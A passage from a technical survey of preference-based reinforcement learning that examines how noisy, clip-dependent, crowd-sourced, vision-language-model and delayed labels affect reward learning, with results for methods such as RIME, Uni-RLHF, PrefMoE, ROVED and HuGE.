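| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

SARA's performance is stable at label error rates up to 20%. Over all tasks and error rates, its advantage over each baseline was statistically significant at the 1% level, though the test treats results at four error rates on the same task as independent.

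However, an agent trained on fixed recordings can score well even when its learned reward is bad. On one walking task with many expert recordings and 40% of labels flipped, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the real rewards. The agent trained on them still scored 94, compared with 108 for an agent trained on the real reward. SARA's rewards had a correlation of 0.51 on that task, which is better evidence for the method than its score of 109.

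### When a surprising label is right

RIME and TREND both treat a label as probably wrong if the reward model finds it surprising. Bayes' rule shows when this is reasonable. If the model gives the teacher's answer a probability $q$ of being correct and that probability is accurate, the chance that the label is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{e\,(1-q)}{e\,(1-q) + (1-e)\,q}.$$

With an error rate of $e = 20\%$, a label with $q = 0.01$ is wrong 96% of the time. For any error rate, a label is equally likely to be right or wrong when $q = e$, which is 0.2 here, and more likely to be right when $q$ is higher.

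By this standard, RIME's filter becomes too strict. When 30% of labels were wrong, its lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, so it kept only labels with a predicted probability of at least 38% on Walker and 49% on Button Press. On Button Press, it therefore left out nearly every label that contradicted the reward model, including many that were probably correct.

The filter can do more damage if the reward model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model scores a shuffle seven points above a proper step, although the teacher prefers the step. With a 20% error rate, about four in five labels favour the step. The model gives those labels a probability of 0.09%, so RIME reverses them. It keeps the fifth label, which is wrong, and the model then trains on five labels that favour the shuffle. Without a filter, the four correct labels would have outweighed the wrong one.

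TREND would leave such corrections out rather than reverse them, unless its three models disagreed about the shuffle. Batch cutting would eliminate a reward function that contradicts four labels in ten, but one that contradicts only two per batch can remain indefinitely. SARA gives a low reward to any behaviour that differs from most of the preferred clips, so it could give a low reward to the first successful backflip.

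Disagreement sampling makes this problem more likely, because it favours queries whose answers the model can't predict well.

Even so, RIME did no worse than PEBBLE when every label was correct, and so every surprising label was informative. It scored 959 to PEBBLE's 877 on Walker and 678 to 620 on Quadruped. On Hammer, it succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 37% for PEBBLE. The warm start may have made up for some of the corrections lost to filtering, since it also helped on its own on Walker when 10% of labels were wrong.

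*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests the opposite failure, in which wrong labels don't look surprising. One program placed errors on the pairs about which RIME's reward model was least certain. Another placed them where the wrong answer agreed best with the model's prediction. With 30% errors, RIME's scores were:

| Task | Random errors | Errors where the model is unsure | Errors that agree with the model |
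|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 498 | 550 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 182 | 408 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 195 | 85 |

Unsurprising errors were more harmful than random ones on Cheetah and Quadruped but less harmful on Walker. This difference may arise because a wrong answer about two similar clips often does little damage, even if it gets past the filter. Results varied widely between runs, so the individual scores are uncertain. The experiments could not include TREND because its code was not public.

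If errors are random flips, asking the same question again could help check a surprising label. At an error rate of 20%, a label with $q = 0.1$ has a 69% chance of being wrong, but this falls to 36% if a second independent answer agrees with it. None of these four methods repeats queries to check labels. The check would be much less useful with people who misread a clip, because they may well misread it the same way twice.

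## 2023–2026: how labels from people and vision-language models go wrong

People misjudge some pairs of clips more often than others. They mix up clips that look alike and miss details that are small, hidden or brief. They can also contradict a benchmark's reward on purpose, as the contractors who judged the Ant robot did in 2017.

### Errors that depend on the clip

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) give each pair of segments its own error rate, $N(\sigma^1,\sigma^2)$. If $N$ is the same for every pair, the errors are the random flips that RIME and TREND target. Li, Kethireddy and Das instead tie $N$ to the clips:

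| Type of noise | Where the errors fall | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Pairs of clips that are alike | Two robots walk with almost the same stride |
| Feature magnitude | Pairs that differ greatly in one physical quantity, such as torque | One robot jerks its joints so hard that its gait looks unstable |
| Margin | Pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal totals | The model cannot yet rank a lunge and a step |
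| Hybrid | Pairs that combine a small margin with one of the first two features | Two similar strides that the model cannot rank either |
| Language model | Pairs that a vision-language model misreads | The ball is in the goal, but the model describes it as out of view |

One version of similarity noise sets the error rate to $N = \min(1, 1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two recordings. Another measures the distance between compressed descriptions of the clips, which a neural network produces. With this formula, the error rate is 1% at a distance of 10, 25% at a distance of 2, and 100% at a distance of 1 or less. Margin noise also reverses every label below its threshold. Both kinds of noise are harsher than ordinary confusion on the pairs they target, because a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time.

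Li and colleagues ran RIME on three locomotion tasks, with eight ways of placing the errors and four overall error rates. RIME's average score was lower than with random flips in 65 of the 96 comparisons, including 20 of the 24 at an error rate of 10%. On three Meta-World tasks, it was lower in 49 of 60. The next table shows some of the locomotion scores when 30% of the labels were wrong, with PEBBLE for comparison:

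| Where the errors fall | Walker: RIME | Walker: PEBBLE | Cheetah: RIME | Cheetah: PEBBLE | Quadruped: RIME | Quadruped: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere (random) | 363 | 535 | 473 | 466 | 313 | 130 |
| Similar recordings | 517 | 361 | 381 | 399 | 214 | 136 |
| Similar compressed descriptions | 663 | 196 | 369 | 490 | 230 | 185 |
| Large torque differences | 625 | 209 | 440 | 307 | 216 | 127 |
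| Large torque differences, small margin | 338 | 216 | 403 | 356 | 130 | 149 |
| Similar recordings, small margin | 369 | 391 | 295 | 514 | 156 | 154 |

On Quadruped, both kinds of hybrid noise cut RIME's score by half or more, although the number of wrong labels stayed the same. The worst case was Cheetah with 40% errors, where RIME scored 309 with random errors and 0 when the errors fell on similar clips with a small margin. PEBBLE still scored 280 with the latter errors. RIME did much better with errors tied to torque alone, perhaps because the wrong labels have an obvious feature in common. On Walker, it did better with most kinds of clip-dependent noise than with random errors, perhaps because mistakes about similar clips do little harm.

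RIME's filter helped more often than not in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but the result depended heavily on the task. In a direct comparison based on the published scores, RIME beat PEBBLE in 54 of the 84 settings with clip-dependent errors, winning 24 of 28 on Quadruped, 20 of 28 on Walker and only 10 of 28 on Cheetah. The paper's abstract states that methods without a filter can outperform a noise-robust one in most settings, which is true only in a weak sense. Li and colleagues counted how often RIME was not the best of four methods, which was 94% of the time on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A filter that made no difference would miss first place about 75% of the time.

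The torque hybrid may also look more harmful than it is. Li and colleagues tried several weightings of its two components and reported a different one for each task and error rate. If they chose the most harmful weighting each time, as seems likely, the comparison with random flips is not quite fair.

Learning from noisy labels is much easier when you know which pairs a teacher tends to misjudge. On Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues trained RIME only on the pairs least likely to be mislabelled. This version consistently beat ordinary RIME when they also knew the overall error rate. When they didn't know it, keeping only the safest half of the pairs still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. People running real labelling projects rarely know the pattern of errors, though similarity would be a reasonable first guess.

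### Crowdworkers and experts

All these errors came from programs. The largest collection of human labels for such tasks comes from *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). The team built a labelling website and paid about 100 crowdworkers to compare clips. The workers were 18 to 45 years old and had no research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The clips came from existing recordings, so the learning was offline.

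To guard against bad labels, Yuan and colleagues showed each worker five examples with their own labels and explanations. They also mixed in some queries that experts had already answered, and discarded labels when accuracy on these queries fell below a threshold. Checks during the work helped them find common misunderstandings and improve the instructions.

They tested the safeguards on a task in SMARTS, a driving simulator, in which a car turns left across traffic. Experts labelled 300 segments. Crowdworkers then labelled batches of 100, first with only the task description, then with the examples added, and then with the filter added too. Their agreement with the experts rose at each stage and reached 98% in the last.

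Some of that increase comes from the filter itself, which removes labels because they disagree with experts. The test also covered only one task, and a car that crashes or gets stuck is probably easier to judge than a robot with a slightly uneven gait. Still, the result shows that much of the initial disagreement arose because people didn't know what the researchers wanted, and that five good examples can partly fix this.

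To see whether the crowd labels were useful, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on them, on a scripted teacher's labels and on the hand-written reward. The table gives averages for their most consistent learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning, with a simple reward network on the first three rows:

| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
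| Four-legged robot in a maze, 6 datasets | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand, 9 datasets | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving, 3 tasks | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels did about as well as scripted ones, and nearly all of the gap on the robot hand came from one hammering dataset. Which labels scored higher also depended on the algorithm and the reward model. With another algorithm, TD3BC, crowd labels averaged 52 on locomotion and scripted labels 75, but with a transformer reward model, crowd labels averaged 72 and scripted labels 63.

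On each of five Atari games, with 2,000 labels per game, crowd labels led to a higher average score than scripted ones, though the difference was tiny on three of them. On Breakout, crowd labels led to 33.5 points and scripted labels to 3.0, while training on the real game score gave 79.9. Crowd labels also worked well on Q\*bert, where the contractors' labels had been of little use in 2017. The new agents had recordings of competent play to learn from, so this doesn't mean that the labellers were better.

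Offline scores are a crude way to judge labels, because an agent can do well with a bad reward if the recordings are good, as in the tests of SARA. Researchers call this the survival instinct. To avoid it, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* on other data. The driving results are more informative, because the left-turn task, where crowd and experts agreed so well, also had the biggest gain. The agent succeeded 70% of the time with crowd labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% with a hand-written reward that combined eight factors.

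### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

Yang and colleagues also checked human labels against the benchmark's reward in two datasets in which a simulated hand turns a pen. The labels came from an earlier project, *Preference Transformer* (2023). They contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in the pen-human dataset and 55% in pen-cloned.

A teacher who guessed every answer would contradict the reward 50% of the time on average, so carelessness could push the rate higher only by luck. In 100 labels, for instance, guessing would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time and at least 60 about 3% of the time. The lower figure could plausibly come from guessing, but the higher one suggests that the labellers were following a different standard or consistently misreading the clips.

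Yang and colleagues call the contradictions noise and conclude that label quality mainly limits their method on these tasks. As evidence, they flipped labels at random on Quadruped and found that every preference-based method they tested got much worse as the error rate approached 50%. But training on mostly wrong labels should have made the agent do badly, and on the pen datasets their method scored 70 and 89, and a competing method 76 and 75. These scores appear to be on the same scale as those in *Uni-RLHF*, where agents trained on the real reward reached 78 and 83.

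Two explanations of this fit the published scores. One is the survival instinct again, since the recordings contain useful behaviour and the method of Yang and colleagues adds an incentive to imitate them on these tasks. The other is that the labellers preferred clips that were good by a sensible standard that happened to conflict with the reward over a short stretch.

Asking people the same question twice would help to tell slips from a different standard. Suppose a labeller contradicts the reward 40% of the time. If the contradictions are independent slips, the two answers to a repeated query will match only 52% of the time, because

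$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

If the labeller is applying a different standard, the answers should match far more often. Showing the clip from another angle or asking a second person would help catch consistent misreadings.

### A drone and the engineer who wrote its reward

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a person disagreeing with a hand-written reward, because that person had designed it. The task was the powerloop, in which a drone flies repeated vertical loops. The reward increased with speed around a circle and penalized jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane.

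The engineer watched 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips of simulated flights and gave 1,000 usable labels. The program discarded and replaced the pairs that the engineer could not judge. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or 17 seconds per label.

| | Engineer preferred clip 1 | Engineer preferred clip 2 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward preferred clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
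| Reward preferred clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the engineer's labels matched the reward on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%). Merk and colleagues argue that the reward is at fault, because the engineer knew the task well and people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, which is hard to express as a score for each moment.

That is probably part of the answer, but knowing the task doesn't prevent slips or make close pairs easier to judge. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer can't see quantities such as energy use, and that a judgement depends on the camera's position. If the camera faces the loop, drift towards or away from the camera is hard to see, yet the reward penalises it heavily. The penalty for one metre of drift out of the plane cancels the reward for six metres per second of speed around the loop. In such cases the engineer would have misjudged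 what happened, even though the reward matched what the engineer wanted. Christiano and colleagues had removed their torque penalty to avoid this kind of conflict.

With these labels, the drone learned to fly powerloops in simulation, and then flew them on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The engineer also used human preferences alone to teach it a vertical figure of eight, a manoeuvre for which nobody had written a reward, and the real drone flew that too. These flights are strong evidence that human labels can be good enough for a fast task with little room for error. They don't show that human labels were better than the reward, because agents trained on the reward or on a program's labels also flew the powerloop on the real drone. No independent viewers rated the flights.

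Merk and colleagues built their method on PrefPPO and changed how it predicts choices. Five reward networks score each step, and the program computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of each clip's total from their outputs. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 98% when the combined standard deviation is 0.5, but only 69% when it is 2. With 1,000 labels from a program, the new method reached 88% of the score of an agent trained on the reward, and PrefPPO 55%. Each figure averages three runs that varied widely.

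### Labellers who judge by different standards

Unlike the drone's single teacher, people in a crowd may judge by different standards. Kaufmann and colleagues describe several ways to handle this: fitting a separate reward function for each person and combining them afterwards, fitting a single function while limiting the damage from inconsistent labels, or fitting a mixture of a few functions. Separate functions keep the most information, but each is fitted to fewer labels.

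*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) adds a single reward function to PEBBLE. Its reward network first turns each state and action into a bell-shaped probability distribution over a small set of internal numbers, then computes the reward from a sample of those numbers. A penalty pulls every distribution towards the same standard one. The network therefore gives two situations different rewards only when the labels strongly support a difference, and conflicting labels move the rewards less. Xue and colleagues were surprised that the penalty needed a weight as large as 100 relative to the ordinary loss.

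They also replaced the plain average over several reward networks with a weighted one. If $D_i$ is the divergence between network $i$'s distribution and the standard one, its weight is

$$G_i = \frac{e^{D_i}}{\sum_j e^{D_j}}.$$

A network that has learned nothing about a situation stays at the standard distribution and gets little weight. If three networks have divergences of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 from that distribution, their weights are 11%, 16% and 73%. However, a network that has memorised a wrong label can diverge as much as one that has learned a correct label. The large penalty may also make the weighting almost irrelevant. If it keeps every divergence below 0.1, all three weights lie between 31% and 36%.

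Their method recovered much of the performance PEBBLE lost with imperfect teachers, on both locomotion and Meta-World tasks. Despite the paper's title, the 100 "annotators" in these experiments were programs. Each had a randomly chosen error rate between 0 and 20%, its own degree of short-sightedness and its own threshold for calling a tie, but all judged by the same ground-truth reward. The experiments therefore test labellers who differ in reliability, but not labellers who differ in what they want, such as someone who prefers a slower, smoother gait.

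Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used a mixture and tested it on real crowd labels, including those from Uni-RLHF. Their model has four reward networks, called experts, on top of a shared transformer that processes the clip. A small routing network looks at the clip $\sigma$ and gives each expert a weight $g_k(\sigma)$, and the reward at each step is the weighted average

$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r^{\,k}_t(\sigma).$$

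An extra penalty keeps the average weights near one quarter each, because otherwise the router might send everything to one expert.

PrefMoE had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks (locomotion, mazes and Meta-World), though no method was best on every task. It also beat an offline version of RIME, but that is weak evidence about filters because the RIME version scored each step separately, while PrefMoE could use the whole clip. PrefMMT, the same model with a single expert, is the fairer baseline.

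PrefMoE's weights depend on the clip and not on who labelled it, a limitation that the design's motivation obscures. An evenly divided crowd therefore still amounts to a tie. PrefMoE can, however, learn that people judge different kinds of clips by different criteria, such as balance when a robot is stumbling and speed when it is running.

### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can compare clips without a person. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, on balancing a pole on a cart and on moving a ball into a goal with a robot arm. They showed it pairs of single images instead of clips. The model first described both images and any differences that mattered for the task, then chose the better one or answered that it was unsure. The program left out the pairs it was unsure about.

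| Task and model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random flips at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Ball, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Ball, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Ball, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, 45.8% of the labels are wrong. When those errors are random, ranking a nearly even pair takes about 140 times as many labels as it would without errors, and the agent trained on such labels failed completely. When the smallest model made the same share of errors, the agent learned to balance the pole fairly well. The model did well enough on the pairs that mattered, and most of its mistakes were on pairs of similar images, such as a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right by nearly the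 same angle.

The other rows don't show the same advantage, and the two larger models had only one run each. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the agent did worse at balancing the pole than with labels flipped at random at the same rate. None of the agents learned to get the ball into the goal. The labeling errors on this task came partly from poor vision. In one image the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. In others the goal almost hid the ball, which could fool a person too. Single images also can't show whether a pole is falling or recovering.

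Newer models have overtaken Qwen2.5-VL, so these error rates don't show how accurate a vision-language teacher can be today. But the same kinds of mistakes may persist, because similar images and hidden objects are hard for any viewer to judge.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to a better teacher

Large vision-language models are also slow. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per query for Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), which is no faster than the human labellers in Christiano et al. (2017). At that speed, 20,000 queries sent one after another take about 28 hours.

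The ROVED method gets most of its labels from a much smaller model that only measures how well an image matches a description. The model turns the image and a phrase such as "open the door" into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the reward for the image is the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up these rewards over each clip gives a label in less than 0.009 seconds. The labels are too coarse to use alone. Agents trained only on rewards from such embeddings had no meaningful success on Meta-World.

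ROVED therefore combines them with a more reliable teacher, using RIME's filter to decide which pairs to send:

1. The teacher answers 250 queries to start the reward model and adapt the embedding model.
2. Every 3,000 steps, the program draws 128 pairs and labels them with the embedding model.
3. The filter keeps some labels, reverses others and sets the doubtful ones aside.
4. From the pairs set aside, the program sends up to 32 to the teacher.
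5. The reward model trains on all these labels, while the embedding model learns from the teacher's answers.

Ghosh and colleagues also train the embedding model to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this training, success rose at first and later fell, because the teacher's early answers were about clumsy behaviour and did not prepare the embedding model for the improved robot's behaviour. The same thing happened when they did not adapt the embedding model at all.

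On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED mostly matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the teacher. It needed 64% fewer answers on Button Press, 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. The reduction was larger when the embedding model had already learned a related task. After training on opening a door, ROVED needed 2,500 answers to learn to open a drawer as well as PEBBLE did with 25,000. With Gemini as the teacher, on a smaller set of tasks, ROVED did as well as or better than the older method, using 10,000 queries instead of 20,000.

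An 80% reduction is large, but ROVED still used thousands of answers on the harder tasks. The teacher in the main experiments was evidently a program, and Ghosh and colleagues did not test how well ROVED works when the better teacher is a person who also makes mistakes.

The filter is the weak point, for the same reason as in the experiments with clip-dependent noise. ROVED trains on 30,000 labels, so if the teacher supplies 5,000, the embedding model supplies the other 25,000. Suppose the embedding model consistently overrates images in which the gripper hides the handle. The reward model learns this error and then assigns high probability to similar labels, so the program never sends those pairs to the teacher. Sending some pairs at random would give the teacher a chance to catch such errors. When Ghosh and colleagues selected all the pairs at random, the results were worse than with the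 full method, though still reasonable. They did not report a mixture of the two, which would use only a small part of the teacher's label budget.

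## 2023–2026: training while labels arrive late

PEBBLE avoids late labels by pausing training during each query session. If the simulator runs 10,000 steps a minute, a nine-minute session loses 90,000 steps. An agent that trains during the session keeps those steps, but it learns from a reward model that lacks the newest labels.

### Late, in bursts or never

Labelling is asynchronous if it runs alongside training, but the labels need not be late. If a labeller answers within seconds and the program uses the answer at once, the agent has hardly changed since the query.

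Label delay runs from the moment the program records a segment to the moment it uses the label:

$$\text{delay} = \text{age of the clip when queried} + \text{wait in the queue} + \text{time to answer} + \text{wait for the next reward update}.$$

PEBBLE's pause makes the last three terms zero when they are counted in training steps. The first term can still be as long as the whole run so far, because PEBBLE takes its clips from stored experience.

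Labels that come in bursts cause problems even when every clip is fresh. Suppose a labeller works for ten minutes in each hour and sees only clips recorded in those ten minutes. No label is late, but for the other 50 minutes the agent trains on a reward model that nobody corrects. At 10,000 steps a minute, it has 500,000 steps to find and exploit an error. The human labellers in the 2018 Atari experiments came back about every six hours, so those experiments had such gaps as well as old clips.

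Some labels never arrive because a labeller closes the browser or the program discards the query. If this happens at random, the only effect is that there are fewer labels. The remaining labels are also biased if the missing answers would have differed from them. For example, people who would have preferred a clip that starts badly and recovers near the end may give up before seeing the recovery.

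### True answers about old behaviour

A correct label is still correct if it arrives an hour late, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit it as well as before because the model has no term for time. But by then the agent may no longer behave as it did in the labelled segments. This is the query–policy misalignment that Hu and colleagues described, and it can result from slow labelling as well as from the choice of queries.

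How much a delay matters depends on how fast the behaviour changes. A delay of 200,000 steps is 40% of a 500,000-step run but 0.4% of a 50-million-step Atari run. A late label still corrects the agent's current behaviour if it exposes an error in the reward model that the agent has been exploiting since the clip was recorded.

PEBBLE can do more with a late label than the 2017 method can. Suppose a label arrives 200,000 steps late and shows that the reward model overrates a shuffle. When PEBBLE next relabels its replay buffer, it lowers the reward of every shuffle there, including those recorded while the label was delayed. The 2017 method has already discarded its old experience, so it applies the corrected reward only to new experience. With its Atari settings, it updates the policy every 80 steps (five in each of 16 copies of the game), so the policy would already have had 2,500 updates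 under the old reward.

Relabelling can't make up for experience the agent never had. If the overrated shuffle kept the robot from trying proper steps, the buffer contains few of them to reward. PEBBLE's published version also pauses training while it waits for labels, so relabelling gives it an advantage over the 2017 method only for clips that were already old when it queried them. For relabelling to help with slow labellers, PEBBLE would have to be changed to keep training while they work.

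### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose the program queues 20 new pairs of clips a minute and the labellers judge 15. The queue grows by five pairs a minute, so 300 are waiting after an hour. If the labellers take the oldest pair first, a pair that joins then waits $300/15 = 20$ minutes. An agent that takes 10,000 steps a minute will take another 200,000 before anyone looks at that pair.

The wait grows throughout the run. A pair that joins the queue after $t$ minutes has $5t$ pairs ahead of it and waits $t/3$ minutes, so a pair that joins after three hours waits an hour. Asking more questions than people can answer is therefore harmful under this rule, even though the number of labels stays the same.

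The labellers could instead take the newest pair first, or the program could drop pairs that have waited too long, say for two minutes. If new pairs arrive at an even pace, the three rules compare like this after one hour:

| Rule | Age of the pairs now getting answers | Steps the agent has taken since | Pairs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 15 minutes | 150,000 | 300 waiting |
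| Newest first | about 5 seconds | about 800 | 300 waiting |
| Oldest first, dropped after 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 20,000 | 40 waiting, 260 dropped |

(The first row says 15 minutes and not 20 because the pair that gets its answer at minute 60 joined at minute 45, when the queue was shorter.)

All three rules yield 900 labels in the hour, so the choice affects only which behaviour the labels describe. Newest first best serves the agent's current needs, and it recovers at once from a break. If the labellers leave for half an hour, another 600 pairs pile up. Under oldest first, the next new pair then waits an hour, but under newest first the labellers resume with the latest clips.

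Labelling the newest pairs first leaves gaps, however. Nobody judges what the agent did during the break unless the labellers later have time to work backwards through pairs that may be hours old. Those answers could still help someone who wants to train another agent on the reward model, but for the current agent they are mostly a waste of human time.

Avoiding the queue would be better still. The program could assemble a pair only when a labeller is free, which limits it to 15 pairs a minute. The GitHub reproduction of the 2017 method came close to this by keeping at most one clip in its queue. Choosing pairs late also helps if the program picks those on which its reward networks disagree, because the networks may come to agree on a pair while it waits. None of this helps if the program fills a new query with old clips from the replay buffer.

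### Uni-RLHF: PEBBLE without the pause

The labelling platform Uni-RLHF, which supplied the crowd labels for offline learning, can also collect labels during training. It copies pairs of clips from the replay buffer into a second store, and the agent keeps training while people label the pairs through a web page. Once enough new labels arrive, Uni-RLHF retrains the reward model and uses it to relabel the rewards in the replay buffer.

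PEBBLE alternates between training and labelling, but Christiano and colleagues had already run the two at the same time in 2017. Yuan and colleagues say that much earlier work alternates, and they wrongly include the 2017 method. Uni-RLHF adds the combination of simultaneous training and labelling with relabelling.

The online experiment taught a simulated two-legged Walker to do front flips, for which a reward is hard to write. It used SAC and mostly PEBBLE's settings:

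1. The robot explored for 20,000 steps without labels, twice as long as in PEBBLE.
2. Every 10,000 steps, the program drew 20 random pairs from the replay buffer and queued them.
3. After every 50 new labels, it retrained the reward model and relabelled the buffer.

After 200 human labels, the robot could do several front flips in a row.

These settings cause some delay even if people answer immediately. The reward model updates after every 50 labels, which is two and a half batches, so the first batch waits 20,000 steps for the third before the model uses it. The clips can be older than that, because the program draws them at random from everything stored. With 200 labels in total, the reward model got only four updates. The robot still learned to flip, so it can evidently tolerate some delay.

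How much label delay training can tolerate is unknown. Yuan and colleagues present the flips as a demonstration, with pictures and videos of the result. They don't report how long the labels took to arrive or compare the run with one that paused to wait for them.

### HuGE: comparisons that only steer exploration

In every method so far, the agent tries to maximise a reward fitted to the labels, so missing or wrong labels affect what it learns to pursue. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) uses human comparisons only to guide where the robot explores. Its method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), is for tasks in which the robot has to reach a known goal, such as a position in a maze or a finished stack of blocks.

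The teacher sees two states that the robot has reached and says which is closer to the goal. A network fitted to these answers with the Bradley–Terry formula gives each state $s$ an estimated distance $d(s)$. For each attempt, the program picks one of the states reached so far, called a breadcrumb, with probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s')}}.$$

The robot returns to the breadcrumb and moves at random from there, sometimes reaching somewhere new. With a large $\alpha$, the program relies heavily on the labels, and with an $\alpha$ of zero, it ignores them.

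The policy learns from the recorded movements through hindsight relabelling. This changes the goal attached to old experience, whereas PEBBLE's relabelling changes the reward. If the robot aimed for the door but ended up at the window, the program stores the recording as an example of reaching the window. The policy then learns by imitation which actions lead from one state to another. This step does not use the human labels.

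Suppose wrong or outdated labels make a dead end look closest to the goal. Its estimated distance is 1, compared with 2 for the right corridor and 4 for the starting room. With $\alpha = 1$, the robot goes to the dead end 71% of the time and to the corridor 26% of the time. It wastes most of its attempts, but it keeps making progress along the corridor and learns the way there correctly. An agent that maximised a reward that peaked in the dead end would learn to stay there.

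Late labels are less of a problem for HuGE largely because they don't have to define the task. Instead, HuGE requires an example of the state the robot should end in. It could not learn that one gait is smoother than another, or that a flip looks clumsy, because these judgements concern how the robot moves, not where it ends up.

### HuGE against a learned reward

Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with PPO trained on a reward model learned as in Christiano et al. (2017), and with PPO trained directly on a hand-written reward. A program used the same hand-written reward to answer the queries. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over four runs, in different units for each task.

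| Task | HuGE | PPO with reward learned from comparisons | PPO with hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE beats the learned reward on every task. On the bottom four tasks, though, PPO did about as badly with the hand-written reward (last column), so better labels would not have helped. Learning the reward from comparisons hurt PPO only on the two navigation tasks. The baseline is also an on-policy method that explores poorly, and PEBBLE might have done better.

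Torne and colleagues tested HuGE itself with noisy and infrequent labels in the four-room task. They added random errors to the distances the scripted teacher used to choose its answers. The robot took longer to learn as the answers got noisier, but it still reached the goal. At one high noise level, the estimated distance had three low points, only one of them at the goal. The researchers argue that an agent trained on this estimate as a reward would get stuck at one of the other two. This is plausible, but they base it on the shape of the estimate, not on results from a preference-trained agent with the same noisy labels.

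They also varied how often the program asked for labels, from after every episode to after every 500. With rarer sessions, the robot needed fewer labels in total but more steps. Rare sessions therefore suit a simulator, which produces steps quickly, while frequent sessions are worth the extra human effort on a real robot, where steps take hours and cause wear. The number of labels per session mattered less. Five at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100, though one at a time was clearly worse.

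The frequency test compared HuGE with dynamical distance learning (DDL), in which a person picks the most promising state and the robot keeps aiming for it until the person picks another. HuGE needed 40% fewer labels than DDL when labelling sessions were 15 or 100 episodes apart, and 59% fewer when they were 500 apart. Two of DDL's four runs failed at 100 episodes, and three failed at 500. Once the robot reaches the chosen state in DDL, it has no new target until the next session. HuGE's network can estimate how far states are from the goal even if nobody has compared them, so it can keep selecting targets closer to the goal while the labellers are away.

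The same ability helps when labels stop. In another test, the program stopped updating the distance network when the robot entered one of the rooms on the way to the goal. The robot still found the goal, but it took longer the earlier the labels stopped. Random exploration also helped, but it would help less in a large space with many wrong turns.

If nobody responds within 30 seconds, HuGE's interface skips the labelling session and training continues. This limits how long an absent labeller can delay training, whereas PEBBLE's pause has no such limit.

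For a simulated kitchen task, 109 people in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels at whatever time suited them. Thirty labels took a person less than two minutes. The robot learned faster from the crowd's labels than from the scripted teacher's, perhaps because the hand-written reward behind the latter was crude. It also did better than with labels from four people, but those four gave only 1,670 labels, so the advantage may not come from the size of the crowd.

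One person gave about 130 labels while a real robot arm learned to pick up and place objects. The paper gives the training time as 20 hours in one place and about 30 in another, so a label came every 9 to 14 minutes on average. A second task, drawing the letter U, took 150 labels over six hours. The robot started from five demonstrations in both cases.

### GEAR: robots that nobody resets

HuGE begins each attempt from the same starting position, so on a real robot someone or something has to put everything back between attempts. Balsells, Torne and colleagues removed this requirement in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023). Their system, GEAR, gives the robot the goal of completing the task, then the goal of returning to the start.

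Without resets, the robot may be somewhere from which it has never found a way to the states that people rated as close to the goal. GEAR therefore estimates how often its training data contain a path from the robot's current state to each candidate state. It discards candidates whose paths are too rare and picks among the rest by their estimated distance to the goal. If none are left, the robot moves at random. GEAR repeats the choice every five steps, while HuGE makes it once per attempt.

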